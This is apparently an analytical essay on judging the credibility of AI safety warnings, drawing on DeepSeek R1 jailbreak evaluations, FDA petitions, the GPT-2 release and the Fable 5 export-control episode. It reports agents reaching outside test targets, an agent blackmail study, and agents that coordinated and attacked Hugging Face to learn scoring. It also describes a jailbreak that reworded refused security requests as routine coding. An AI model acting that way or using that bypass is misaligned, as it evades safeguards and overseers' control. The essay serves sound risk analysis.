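Cisco sells products that protect AI systems from attack, so it gains when models look vulnerable, but it had no obvious reason to prefer Meta's open-weight model, Llama, to DeepSeek's R1. Its results agree with Amodei's claim that R1 was the worst, but they also show that Llama was almost as bad, which he didn't mention. The difference was only two requests out of 50, which could easily be luck. GPT-4o, which millions of people were using, also refused very little.

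CAISI published its own evaluation on 30 September 2025. It compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. CAISI considered R1-0528, an updated R1, to be DeepSeek's most secure model. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI also tested whether agents follow malicious instructions they come across, for example in an email they read for a user. Agents based on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely to do so as agents based on the American models.

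These figures support Amodei's general point that DeepSeek's safeguards were weak, but they don't confirm his specific claim, because CAISI didn't repeat Anthropic's biological test and studied a later model. CAISI's comparison was also harder on DeepSeek than Cisco's was, since GPT-5 came out in August 2025, about ten weeks after R1-0528. American labs may also have trained their models to resist that jailbreak because it was common. If so, the 8% figure makes those models look safer than they would be against a new one.

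### A government judging a foreign company

CAISI wasn't neutral about DeepSeek. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Trump administration asked CAISI to examine Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points. When CAISI published its evaluation, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that relying on foreign AI was dangerous and shortsighted. His department also administers the export controls that Amodei wanted to tighten. If DeepSeek's safeguards had been excellent, CAISI might have published its report with much less publicity, or not at all.

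That is a reason to be suspicious of which tests CAISI chose and how it described them, but much less of a reason to doubt the numbers. DeepSeek had published the weights, so CAISI could test the models without permission. DeepSeek, a university in any country, or a government that distrusts both Washington and Beijing could run a similar test and publish any result that differed.

The best confirmation came from DeepSeek, which had an interest in R1 appearing safe. In a September 2025 paper in *Nature*, its researchers acknowledged that jailbreaks could make R1 produce dangerous content, such as plans for making explosives, and that R1's reasoning ability could make such plans more workable. They rated R1's built-in safety as moderate, comparable to that of GPT-4o. Their account is close to what Cisco had found and less damning than what a listener might have concluded from Amodei's remarks.

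### From a measured behaviour to a policy

Confirmation works best for claims about what a model does under stated conditions. Cisco, CAISI and DeepSeek had different interests and used different methods, but all found that R1 or its update would often produce harmful content after a jailbreak, so a reasonable recipient should accept that finding. Tests of the model can't establish how much harm would follow, because that depends on facts about people that they don't measure.

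Two experts who accept CAISI's figures can still disagree by a factor of 100 about how dangerous weak safeguards are. Suppose 100 people a year ask a model for help with a biological weapon, and the model answers 94 of them. With safeguards as good as the American models' in CAISI's test, it would answer only 8, so the weak safeguards account for 86 extra answers. One expert thinks 1 in 10 of these answers contains something the person couldn't have found elsewhere, and another thinks it is 1 in 1,000. Both think 1 in 100 people who receive such information could use it in an attack. The first expert therefore expects 0.086 extra attacks a year, or about one every 12 years, and the second expects about one every 1,200 years.

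Both estimates are also too high if determined attackers can remove the safeguards, as they often can with an open-weight model. An R1 that refused every request in CAISI's test might then be nearly as useful to them as the one DeepSeek released. The risk would depend on how much the model knows about biology, not on how often it refuses.

Even if people agreed on an estimate of the harm, it wouldn't show that export controls were the right remedy. Fewer chips might make DeepSeek's next model less capable, but they wouldn't give it better safeguards or remove R1 from the computers of people who had already downloaded it. Amodei's main argument for the controls was that China shouldn't match American AI for military purposes, which doesn't depend on whether R1 refused questions about biological weapons.

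## How accurate have such warnings been?

A recipient who can't check a warning or find an independent party to confirm it can still look at how the company's earlier warnings turned out. If most of them were false, the next one deserves less weight. A company that knows its rivals are tracking its false warnings also has a reason to be careful.

### When a reputation keeps a company honest

*A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) models a recipient who must repeatedly decide whether to trust an adviser whose motives are uncertain. The adviser might be a friend, who wants what the recipient wants, or an enemy, who wants the opposite. Both claim to be friends, so the recipient can judge only by whether past advice was accurate. This gives an enemy a reason to tell the truth for a while, to build trust that can be exploited later. The enemy lies when the gain from one successful lie exceeds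 the value of the trust that would be lost.

Suppose a company gains 3 each time its rivals believe a true warning, and could gain 12 from one false warning. If it lies, there is an 80% chance that its rivals will find out and never believe it again. If it expects to issue ten more warnings, its expected loss from lying is 80% of 30, or 24, which is more than the 12 it would gain, so it tells the truth. If it expects to issue only two more, the expected loss is 4.8, so it lies. It would also lie with ten warnings left if the chance of discovery were only 30%, because the expected loss would then be 9.

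A record of accurate warnings is weaker evidence of honesty than it looks, because an opportunist may tell the truth about minor problems to save its credibility for something bigger. Suppose a lab thinks a rival is equally likely to be honest or an opportunist, and the rival then issues five such warnings, all accurate. If an opportunist would have lied in 20% of such cases, the probability that the rival is honest rises to 75%. If an opportunist would have told the truth all five times, the probability stays at 50%. A company's accurate reports of software flaws are therefore poor evidence about whether it would exaggerate when it asks the whole industry to pause.

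A stock-market listing is one occasion when a company might sacrifice its credibility, because a single exaggeration is unusually profitable then. Its founders and early investors may gain more from a high share price that month than from being believed for years. The company still has some reason to be honest, since it will have customers afterwards and shareholders who can sue.

Reputation can still discourage a company from bluffing about an imminent catastrophe. A company that sincerely expects the catastrophe has little future reputation to protect, but it isn't lying. A bluffing company doesn't expect the catastrophe, so it should expect to be around when its prediction fails. Reputation won't discourage bluffing if the company never says when the catastrophe will come, or if other people act on the warning and nobody finds out whether it was true.

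A company may also withhold a useful warning to protect its reputation. If its evidence suggests a 10% chance of danger, a warning has a 90% chance of being false, and the company may say nothing to avoid ridicule. Its rivals would still want to know, since even a 10% chance of danger can justify a cheap test. Companies will share fewer correct warnings if recipients punish every false alarm.

### Petitions against generic drugs

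The drug industry provides a base rate for the accuracy of warnings about competitors. When the patents on a brand-name drug expire or fail in court, other companies can sell generic copies. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves a copy if it has the same active ingredient and the body absorbs it at the same rate and to the same extent. Once generics arrive, the brand loses 45% to 90% of its market share within a year. Delaying them by even a few months can be worth hundreds of millions of dollars to the brand's manufacturer, according to *Empirical Evidence of Drug Pricing Games* (2017).

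Anyone can file a "citizen petition" asking the FDA to act on a concern. A 505(q) petition asks it to act on a generic drug awaiting approval, for example by demanding more tests. Carrier and Minniti (2016), in *Citizen Petitions*, studied all 124 of the 505(q) petitions filed from 2011 to 2015. Brand-name manufacturers had filed about nine in ten of them. The FDA had decided 109 by the time of the study, and Carrier and Minniti counted 100 of those decisions (92%) as denials.

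That figure depends on how Carrier and Minniti counted 23 split decisions, in which the FDA granted one request and denied another. They read each decision and classed 17 as denials in substance and 6 as grants. In one, the FDA refused to require extra testing of generic versions of Restasis, an eye medicine, but agreed to disclose the testing methods it would accept. They reasonably counted this as a denial. Because they are critics of the petitions, their figures are worth comparing with the FDA's, which put split decisions in a separate category. The FDA's figures, from its *Sixteenth Annual Report on Delays in Approvals of Applications*, exclude eight petitions that the filers withdrew.

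| Count | Decisions | Granted | Split | Denied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carrier and Minniti, filed 2011–2015, split decisions separate | 109 | 3% | 21% | 76% |
| Carrier and Minniti, split decisions reclassified | 109 | 8% | – | 92% |
| FDA, resolved in fiscal years 2008–2023 | 257 | 4% | 23% | 74% |

If the FDA's 58 split decisions included the same proportion of real grants as Carrier and Minniti's 23, the FDA would have granted about 10% of the petitions in substance and denied about 90%. The nine-in-ten figure applies to the longer period only if this reclassification is right. Without it, we can say only that the FDA fully rejected about three quarters of the petitions.

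The timing of the petitions is suspicious. For 50 of the 129 brand products involved, a company filed a petition within six months of the expiry of a patent or other legal protection from generics. The FDA denied 49 of these 50 petitions. It also denied 30 of the 31 longer-than-average petitions that it decided.

A bad record doesn't always stop a company from filing more warnings. Between 2008 and 2015, Teva filed eight petitions against generic versions of Copaxone, its multiple sclerosis drug with sales of about $3 billion a year. The FDA denied all eight, the last on the day it approved a competitor's generic. Teva filed again after seven failures because the law still required the FDA to answer the eighth petition within 150 days. Meeting that deadline takes staff away from other work, including reviewing petitions from people with no commercial interest who have found a safety problem.

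Estimates of how long petitions delay generics vary. According to Carrier and Minniti, the FDA reported that six petitions delayed eight generics by 9 to 138 days between fiscal years 2008 and 2015. The FDA's *Annual CDER Reports to Congress* list one more delay, of 28 days, in 2016 and none in 2017. In 2023 the agency approved 782 generics and delayed none because of a petition.

These counts leave out any informal delay. Carrier and Minniti found 23 generics that the FDA approved within a month of denying a petition against them, including six approved on the day of the denial. They suspect that the FDA had been waiting to deal with the petitions first. But ten of the 23 were copies of Seroquel that the FDA approved on a single day, and some of the others may have been ready for approval at about that time.

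### Why a denied petition may not be a false alarm

The law allows the FDA to delay a generic because of a petition only if it decides that the delay is necessary to protect public health. RAPS, a society for people who work in drug regulation, counted at least seven such decisions made by 2013. These delays are therefore evidence that some petitions raised serious concerns, as well as a measure of the harm that petitions do to competitors.

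The FDA also counts a petition as denied when it rejects a request without commenting on the substance. In other cases, the FDA accepts the concern but rejects the remedy, much as New York did with Edison's warnings about electric wires. Abbott, which sold the testosterone gel AndroGel, asked the FDA to change how it rated the equivalence of competing gels. The FDA refused, but agreed that differences between the gels' labels could confuse people and said it would consider them further. Carrier and Minniti counted this as a denial, although Abbott had pointed out a small but real problem.

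Some petitions raised more serious problems. In May 2011, Lehigh Valley Technologies and Glenmark Generics asked the FDA not to approve new oxycodone painkillers unless they met limits on impurities that might damage DNA. The FDA had been trying to reduce these impurities since 2002. It agreed that manufacturers must meet the limits or submit studies showing that the impurities were not expected to cause cancer or mutations. It refused to require further stability tests because it didn't expect the impurities to increase over time.

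Only one of the 50 late petitions succeeded. It concerned a generic version of Suboxone, a treatment for opioid addiction, and the FDA agreed that the application should include data showing minimal impurities. If the FDA had dismissed every petition with suspicious timing, it would have been right in the other 49 cases but would have missed this one.

The FDA received 37 of these petitions in 2013 but only four in fiscal year 2023. In 2019 it announced that it would name petitions filed mainly to cause delay and refer them to the Federal Trade Commission, and it did so in December 2021 with a petition that, in its view, raised no valid scientific or regulatory issue. The agency thinks the 2019 policy may have contributed to the decline.

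The drug petitions' 8% success rate is probably too low an estimate for AI warnings. A drug company can profit from a petition that fails, because the FDA has to spend time on it, whereas a rival lab can ignore a blog post. Software vendors rarely reject a report from Google's Project Zero, which demonstrates each flaw and would quickly face embarrassment over a false report. An AI company's warning is probably closer in accuracy to the drug petitions if it contains no evidence, and closer to Project Zero's reports if rivals can repeat the test.

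### How to score an AI warning

No regulator rules on AI warnings as the FDA rules on petitions, so people have to score them for themselves. Before looking at what happened, a scorer should write down:

- who issued the warning, on what date, and in what words;
- what event would make it true;
- the date by which the event should have happened;
- what the company said a model could do, separately from the harm it said would follow.

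Companies rarely supply all of this. If a warning has no deadline, the scorer can choose one, such as two years, but should use the same one for every company.

Vague warnings deserve little credit even when they come true. Suppose a company warns that AI will contribute to a serious accident within ten years. A well-informed company might be right about such claims 95% of the time, and a company that was guessing might be right 90% of the time. A correct prediction would then be only about 1.06 times as likely to come from a well-informed company as from one that was guessing. For a more specific warning, such as that an AI agent will break into an outside company's systems within two years, the figures might be 60% and 10%, which would make a correct prediction six times as likely from the well-informed company.

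A warning can describe a real danger but predict it too early. Suppose a company says that a model will flood the internet with fake news by 2020, and a later model does so in 2024. Anyone scoring the warning should count it as a miss, and give separate credit if the company also said that the danger would grow with later models. If such misses didn't count, no warning could ever fail, because its defenders could always ask for more time.

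Warnings that people heeded are the hardest to score. In the 1990s programmers warned that computers that stored years as two digits would fail on 1 January 2000. Companies and governments spent heavily on repairs, and few important systems failed. But some countries that had spent much less also had few serious failures, which suggests that at least some of the repairs elsewhere were unnecessary.

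In many warnings, a company says only that something might happen. Its accuracy would be much easier to score if it gave a probability. A common score is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), so lower scores are better.

| Stated probability | Penalty if it happens | Penalty if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
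| 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 |

A company that believes the probability is 10% expects a penalty of 0.09 if it says so, and 0.25 if it says 50% to attract attention. Over many warnings, exaggeration would raise its average penalty.

People also remember warnings selectively, with a company's supporters recalling those that came true and its critics recalling the rest. Listing the warnings from system cards and official posts first, and then scoring every one, would correct for this. The table below falls short of that standard because it includes only prominent warnings.

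| Warning | Warner and date | Deadline | Capability | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 could mass-produce fake news, spam and abuse | OpenAI, February 2019 | None | Largely confirmed | Not found by November 2019; later models were misused |
| Claude Opus 4 might help novices make biological weapons | Anthropic, May 2025 | None | Neither confirmed nor ruled out | None publicly known |
| ChatGPT agent might do the same | OpenAI, July 2025 | None | Neither confirmed nor ruled out | None publicly known |
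| AI agents with little supervision might take harmful actions that nobody had authorised | Anthropic, June 2025 | None | Confirmed in 2026 | Real but limited |
| A group of agents might be able to take over much of the internet | Amodei, September 2026 | March to September 2027 | Not yet due | Not yet due |

### GPT-2

On 14 February 2019, OpenAI announced a language model that could write coherent paragraphs on almost any subject. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the company said it would not release the trained model because of concerns about malicious uses, including fake news, impersonation, abusive posts, and spam or phishing (messages that trick people into revealing passwords). It released only a version about 8% as large.

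Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, reported that many researchers in the field complained that GPT-2 was nothing special and that OpenAI was withholding it for publicity. EFF, a digital-rights group, thought the danger was worth discussing but criticised OpenAI for hinting at it without supporting evidence. OpenAI also had a reason to want attention, since the following month it set up a for-profit arm to raise money.

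By May, OpenAI was calling its policy a "staged release", according to MIT Technology Review. It published larger and larger versions while outside researchers studied the full model, which it released in November. Its follow-up report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), found no direct misuse in the public forums OpenAI had monitored.

The warning was largely right about GPT-2's capability. When OpenAI released the full model, it reported that people surveyed by Cornell University researchers had rated the credibility of the model's writing at 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.07 for a version about a quarter of the size. On harm, OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had seen some discussion of using the model for spam and phishing, but no evidence that anyone had done so.

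OpenAI's search for misuse was a weaker test of the warning than it appears. OpenAI admitted that it couldn't be aware of every threat, and a competent spammer wouldn't discuss the work on a public forum. The full model had only just come out, so the search could cover only the smaller versions, the largest of which had been public for less than three months. Perhaps the delay in releasing the full model prevented some misuse, but a version half the size was almost as convincing, with a credibility score of 6.72, and OpenAI found no misuse of that either.

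The claim of harm therefore failed as a warning about GPT-2 itself, but it was early as a warning about language models in general. OpenAI said in August 2019 that the problems of large models would grow over time, and in May 2024 it reported shutting down five covert influence operations that used its models. But it said the models had not helped these operations reach many more people. The 2019 announcement gave no date and no measure of success, so OpenAI deserves some credit for foreseeing the kind of misuse, but not much for predicting when it would come or how serious it would be.

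### Biological weapons

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025 under stricter safeguards than it had used before. It could no longer rule out that the model could significantly help someone with a basic scientific education make a biological or similar weapon, though it had not determined that the model could do so. On 17 July OpenAI took the same precaution with ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that could carry out tasks on a computer, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

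Both companies then turned on filters to block dangerous requests. If no attack followed, that could mean either that the filters had worked or that there had never been a danger. An experiment that summer avoided this problem by giving novices the models without the filters.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 153 people with little or no laboratory experience had 39 four-hour sessions in a Massachusetts laboratory. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet without AI, and 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4. Nobody taught the participants any biology. The main outcome was whether a participant completed three tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence: growing human cells, assembling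 DNA, and producing a harmless virus. The staff who judged the results didn't know who had used AI.

| Result | Internet and AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Completed the cell-growing task | 68.8% | 55.3% |

The main outcome slightly favoured the group without AI, but the difference was not statistically significant. On the cell-growing task, the AI group's advantage fell just short of significance, though it was significant among people who attended nearly every session. The AI group also did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. In a later analysis, Hong and colleagues combined the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62 times.

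The models often gave the wrong DNA sequences or materials, and novices couldn't easily spot the errors. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, perhaps because lab technique is easier to copy from a video than from text. Scores on biology tests, where models had beaten experts, therefore overstated how much the models would help a beginner in a lab.

Too few people in either group finished for the trial to settle whether AI helped. It had only a 36% chance of detecting an effect if AI doubled the odds of completing the three tasks, and a 73% chance if AI tripled them. Suppose a reader had thought it equally likely that AI tripled the odds or made no difference. The trial would show no significant difference 27% of the time in the first case and about 95% of the time in the second, so that result lowers the probability of a tripling from 50% to 22%. If the reader had instead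 thought doubling and no difference equally likely, the probability of a doubling would fall only to 40%.

The trial also left out parts of the danger. It tested beginners rather than trained biologists, and they didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory. Skipping those stages might have made the task easier than a real attack, but AI might also have helped with them. The trial is a better test of Anthropic's warning than of OpenAI's, because participants could use Claude Opus 4 throughout, while ChatGPT agent was not among the listed models and OpenAI's GPT-5 was available only for the last two weeks. Newer models may help more than the ones tested.

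Neither company had predicted an attack, so the trial did not prove them wrong. If either had said its model would transform what a novice could do, the trial would be strong evidence against that claim. People who repeat these classifications as if the companies had found such an effect claim more than the companies did.

A commercial motive is not needed to explain the labs' caution, because people with no model to sell also overestimated AI's effect. In a related survey, subject experts and experienced forecasters predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete the three tasks. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that leading labs set up, helped fund the trial and had a representative on its advisory board, but funders had no authority over the design.

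### Agents acting without permission

Warnings about agents were more accurate. As early as June 2016, Amodei, then at Google, and five colleagues from Google, OpenAI and two universities wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper on practical safety problems. One problem was that a system might find a way to collect its reward without doing what its designers wanted. This mechanism was specific, but the paper was a research agenda and gave no date by which to expect serious harm.

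OpenAI described a small example in the September 2024 system card for its o1 model. During a hacking test, the target computer failed to start, and the model found a badly configured control system outside the target and used it to get the answer. OpenAI called the behaviour benign but said it reflected elements of power-seeking. Anthropic went further in its June 2025 blackmail study, advising caution about giving models access to sensitive information with little human oversight.

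Both companies' agents broke into real organisations the following year. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a security test, although nobody had told them to. METR's investigation, published in August, found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been exchanging messages, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests, according to Anadolu Agency.

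The general warning that agents might take harmful actions without permission therefore came true about a year after Anthropic's study. The details matched poorly, since the study's agents turned against their own employer and OpenAI's attacked an outside company, apparently to learn how the test would score them. The 2016 paper and the o1 incident resemble the attack more closely. Still, the attack weakens one objection to the blackmail study, that agents would do such things only in contrived stories.

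The labs' own tests also caused the incidents the labs had warned about. OpenAI knew in 2024 that a model might leave the intended target of a hacking test. The July attack is therefore evidence that the earlier warning was sound and that OpenAI hadn't protected against the risk well enough. A recipient can believe a company's warning about a danger even while doubting its ability to manage it.

### Critics and defenders

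Some warnings have come true, contrary to what critics say. The intrusions are one example, and the British government's tests confirmed that Mythos Preview was unusually good at hacking. The critics are right if they mean that no AI catastrophe has happened, but that is weak evidence about a danger that was always supposed to be rare. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that the chance of a catastrophe is 2% a year or zero. Even if it is 2%, five years without a catastrophe are 90% likely, so the probability that the danger is real falls only from 50% to about 47%.

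Defenders of such warnings are also wrong to count every incident as a vindication. If a company issues 50 vague warnings, and each has a 10% chance of resembling something in the news within a year, about five will seem to come true even if the company knows nothing. An incident should count as evidence only for a warning that described it. For example, human operators chose the targets in the espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in 2025. If Anthropic's account is right, the campaign supports warnings about criminals and spies misusing AI, but not warnings about AI agents acting on their own.

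In the cases scored here, the companies predicted what models could do more accurately than they predicted harm. We should expect this, since companies can test a model before issuing a warning, while harm also depends on how many people want to misuse it and what stops them. But the pattern comes from a handful of famous cases.

There are far too few warnings to rate any one company's accuracy. Anthropic and OpenAI each have two capability warnings in the table, one confirmed and one still uncertain. If the uncertain ones count as misses, each company has one success in two, and the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from 9% to 91%. Ten successes in 20 would still leave a range of 30% to 70%. A full rating would also need a list of the dangers each company failed to mention and of the times it looked for a problem and correctly reported none.

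Amodei's warning of September 2026 will be easier to check than most, because he gave a period of 6 to 12 months. But he didn't give a probability or say how to test whether agents can take over much of the internet. Unless he and his critics agree on a test before September 2027, they will probably disagree about whether he was right.

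## What happened when Amazon warned the White House about Anthropic's Fable 5?

On 11 June 2026, Amazon told the US government that its researchers had found a way past the safeguards on Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had released two days earlier. The government imposed export controls the next day, and Anthropic switched the model off for everyone that evening. Amazon was one of Anthropic's largest investors but also a competitor. Very few outsiders have read Amazon's report, so most people have to judge the warning from what the parties say about it.

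### From release to shutdown

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 use the same underlying model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Fable 5 had strong filters to keep the public from using the model's hacking skills, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a few trusted organisations. The table lists the main events in US Eastern Time.

| Date | Event | Who says so |
|---|---|---|
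| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models | Anthropic |
| 11 June | Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, tells Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about the bypass | Unnamed sources |
| 11–12 June | At least five other companies call senior officials | Unnamed sources |
| 12 June, 1 p.m. | Officials give Anthropic 90 minutes to withdraw the models | Unnamed source at Anthropic |
| 12 June, 5:21 p.m. | Anthropic receives the export-control order | Anthropic |
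| 12 June, about 10 p.m. | Users lose access | News reports |
| 26 June | The government lets some American organisations use Mythos 5 again | Anthropic |
| 30 June | The government lifts the controls | Anthropic and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns | Anthropic |

It is unclear how deliberate Amazon's warning was. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic about the bypass, and that Jassy mentioned it to White House officials on a call about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell Bessent, who was leading the administration's response to Mythos. Jassy did so the same day, adding that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every leading lab's models. This account comes from two unnamed people familiar with Amazon, and it suits the company because mentioning the bypass in passing seems less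 calculating than calling to complain about it.

Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* describes a more formal warning, in which Amazon called officials on Thursday night to share a report on the bypass, according to unnamed sources. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, notes that a source told Politico the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model, but thinks it is unclear whether Amazon ran its tests at the White House's request. Amazon has said only that governments often ask its advice on security risks and that it keeps the details private. If the government did ask, the warning is a little more credible, because Amazon would have had to answer even if the finding hadn't suited it.

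Accounts of what happened that Friday also conflict. David Sacks, who had accused Anthropic of regulatory capture in 2025 and was still advising the president, wrote on X that the administration had asked Amodei to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), Sacks presented this as what he believed after talking to people inside and outside government, so his account is at least partly second-hand. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), a source close to Anthropic said the company had not refused to resolve the issue. Anthropic kept the models online until the order arrived, but it could have done that while offering to work on a fix.

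The order barred all foreign nationals from using either model, including those who lived in the United States and those who worked for Anthropic. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone.

Officials were worried about Anthropic before Jassy called. According to the White House, the company had given Mythos to a foreign organisation with direct ties to the Chinese Communist Party, and the administration had threatened export controls over this a couple of weeks earlier. A source close to Anthropic said it had revoked the organisation's access without any such threat. The Washington Post reported that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency controls even before Fable 5 came out. Albergotti (2026), in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, cites an unnamed source who said the White House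 acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. Anthropic said officials never raised this when they discussed the bypass. The speed of the order is therefore a poor measure of how convincing Amazon's report was, because the same report might have had much less effect on officials who trusted Anthropic.

### What the warning cost Amazon

Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic since 2023. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic also accounted for more than half of Amazon's record profits in the previous quarter. If Amazon's stake had been worth only the $13 billion it invested, a 5% fall in Anthropic's value would have cost Amazon $650 million. Amazon also supplies chips that Anthropic uses to train and run its models, and sells access to Claude through its cloud business, AWS. The Next Web (2026) reported that the shutdown also affected AWS.

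As an investor in Anthropic, Amazon had a reason to keep quiet about a flaw, or to report it only to Anthropic. As a seller of Claude, it wanted the flaw fixed before customers or hackers found it, but it didn't want a shutdown that left its customers without the model. Amazon also had a reason to exaggerate, because customers who lost Fable 5 needed a replacement and it had its own Nova models. This motive was probably the weakest of the three, since many of those customers would have gone to OpenAI or Google instead.

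On balance, Amazon's warning looks like a statement against interest. It may also meet Spence's condition that a false warning should hurt the sender more than an honest one. An investor that thought a flaw was dangerous could protect its investment by reporting it, because a serious attack using Fable 5 could hurt Anthropic more than a brief withdrawal would. Reporting a flaw it thought was harmless would only damage that investment.

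But this depends on what Jassy expected to happen. The government had never used export controls to restrict an AI model, and Herrera and Nolan say it is unclear whether he foresaw them. If he expected officials to ask Anthropic for a quick repair, he thought the warning would do Amazon very little harm, and it is weaker evidence of how serious he thought the danger was. He almost certainly knew that relations between Anthropic and the administration were tense.

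Amazon also gave its warning in private, so it wasn't advertising. But outsiders can't catch the mistakes in a private warning. Amazon has never publicly confirmed what Jassy said, and nobody could hold him to a particular claim about how dangerous the bypass was.

Even less is known about the other callers, because Axios didn't name them or report what they said. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, refers to reports that researchers at several other companies had also jailbroken Fable 5, which would be much better evidence than calls from executives who had heard about Amazon's result. In the first section's example, a competitor's warning had a likelihood ratio of 2. If five such callers had each run their own test, with independent errors, their combined ratio would be 32, raising the probability of danger from 10% to 78%. The officials who took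 the calls could have asked whether the callers had run their own tests, since five callers repeating Amazon's finding would add nothing to it.

### How serious the bypass was

Katie Moussouris has given the fullest public description of Amazon's report. She runs Luta Security, which helps organisations handle reports of software flaws, and co-wrote the international standards on the subject. Anthropic showed her the report privately and asked for her opinion. She wrote in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* that she appeared to be the only outside expert who had read it.

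According to Moussouris, Amazon's researchers tested Fable 5 on open-source code with publicly known flaws and on new code in which they had planted flaws. The model refused to look for the security problems but complied when the researchers reworded the request as ordinary programming work. After several manual steps, they had scripts for testing the repairs. She thought this was exactly the help that defenders need from AI, and that removing this ability would make the model worse at repairing software.

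Sacks thought the bypass was serious because Anthropic had told everyone that Mythos-class models were too dangerous for the public, and he saw getting around the safeguards as a way to operate a cyberweapon. An administration official told Axios that the government did not regard other companies' models as national security threats, because they did not reach Mythos's level.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published on the day of the order, called the bypass narrow. The company said it had seen the bypass reveal only a few minor flaws that were already publicly known, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without any bypass. It also said that no tester had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of forbidden behaviour.

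Anthropic often warns about the dangers of AI, but here it had good reason to play one down. It was defending a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people, and it had filed to list its shares. Its first statement also didn't mention that in one case Fable 5 had produced code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw, which Anthropic disclosed on 30 June. In a later post, Anthropic listed exploit development among the high-risk uses that Fable 5's filters should block. Moussouris, who had read about the same experiments, described the output as scripts that test whether a repair works. Both descriptions could be accurate, since a script that attacks a program can also show whether a repair works.

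Anthropic then repeated the tests on other models. It reported that many less capable models, including its own Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. All eight models it tried could produce the same demonstration of an exploit, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and cheap model. If that is right, anyone who used the bypass could have got the same results from another model.

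Anthropic did this re-run itself, and it had the most to gain from a reassuring result. Its post doesn't give the prompts, the number of attempts or the transcripts, so readers can't repeat the test. Moussouris also wrote that other frontier models would find the same flaws, but she didn't report an experiment. Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* also describes the bypass as minor at most, but says Techzine knew very little about the details. Neither account is an independent repeat of the test, which anyone with Amazon's report could do fairly easily because GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 are publicly available.

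Even a perfect repeat of Amazon's test wouldn't show how severe the bypass was, because Amazon used known and planted flaws, which weaker models can also find. If the bypass had unlocked all of Mythos's hacking skill, Fable 5 would have found these flaws in, say, 99% of cases. If it had unlocked only routine skills, the model might still have found them in 95%. Amazon's result would then have a likelihood ratio of about 1.04, which makes it very weak evidence that the bypass was severe. Anthropic's re-run explains why the ratio is so low, but it doesn't show that the bypass would have failed on harder targets.

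A better test would use flaws that Mythos 5 can find and GPT-5.5 can't. If Fable 5 also found them when someone used the bypass, Sacks would be right that the safeguards had failed in their main purpose. Anthropic says the technique exposed no capability unique to Mythos, but it hasn't published such a test.

Amazon's finding was true. After a change of wording, Fable 5 did something it had previously refused to do, and Anthropic accepted the finding and changed its filters. Nobody has published evidence that the bypass gave access to Mythos's most dangerous skills, so the claim that it was a national security threat looks exaggerated. It is harder to say who exaggerated. Amazon's researchers may have described their results accurately, and the finding might have sounded worse as it passed from them to Jassy, to Bessent, and then to officials who already distrusted Anthropic.

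### Who checked the evidence

Amazon's warning was much easier to check than a blog post without data, because there was a written report and its recipients could test the model themselves. But the report wasn't public, and Anthropic says the government gave it only verbal evidence of the bypass before the order. Anthropic had to work out which report the officials were relying on.

The published accounts mention no government test of the bypass between Jassy's call on Thursday and the order on Friday afternoon. CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, would have been the obvious body to run one. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, cites a Politico report that officials were unmoved by Amodei's arguments because they felt they had "proof". As far as is publicly known, their only confirmation came from the other callers.

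Afterwards CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI belongs to the department that had imposed the controls, so its praise for the old safeguards is more believable because it was awkward for the department. But the statement comes from Anthropic, at a time when both sides wanted to end the dispute. Safeguards can also be very strong in general and still have one serious gap.

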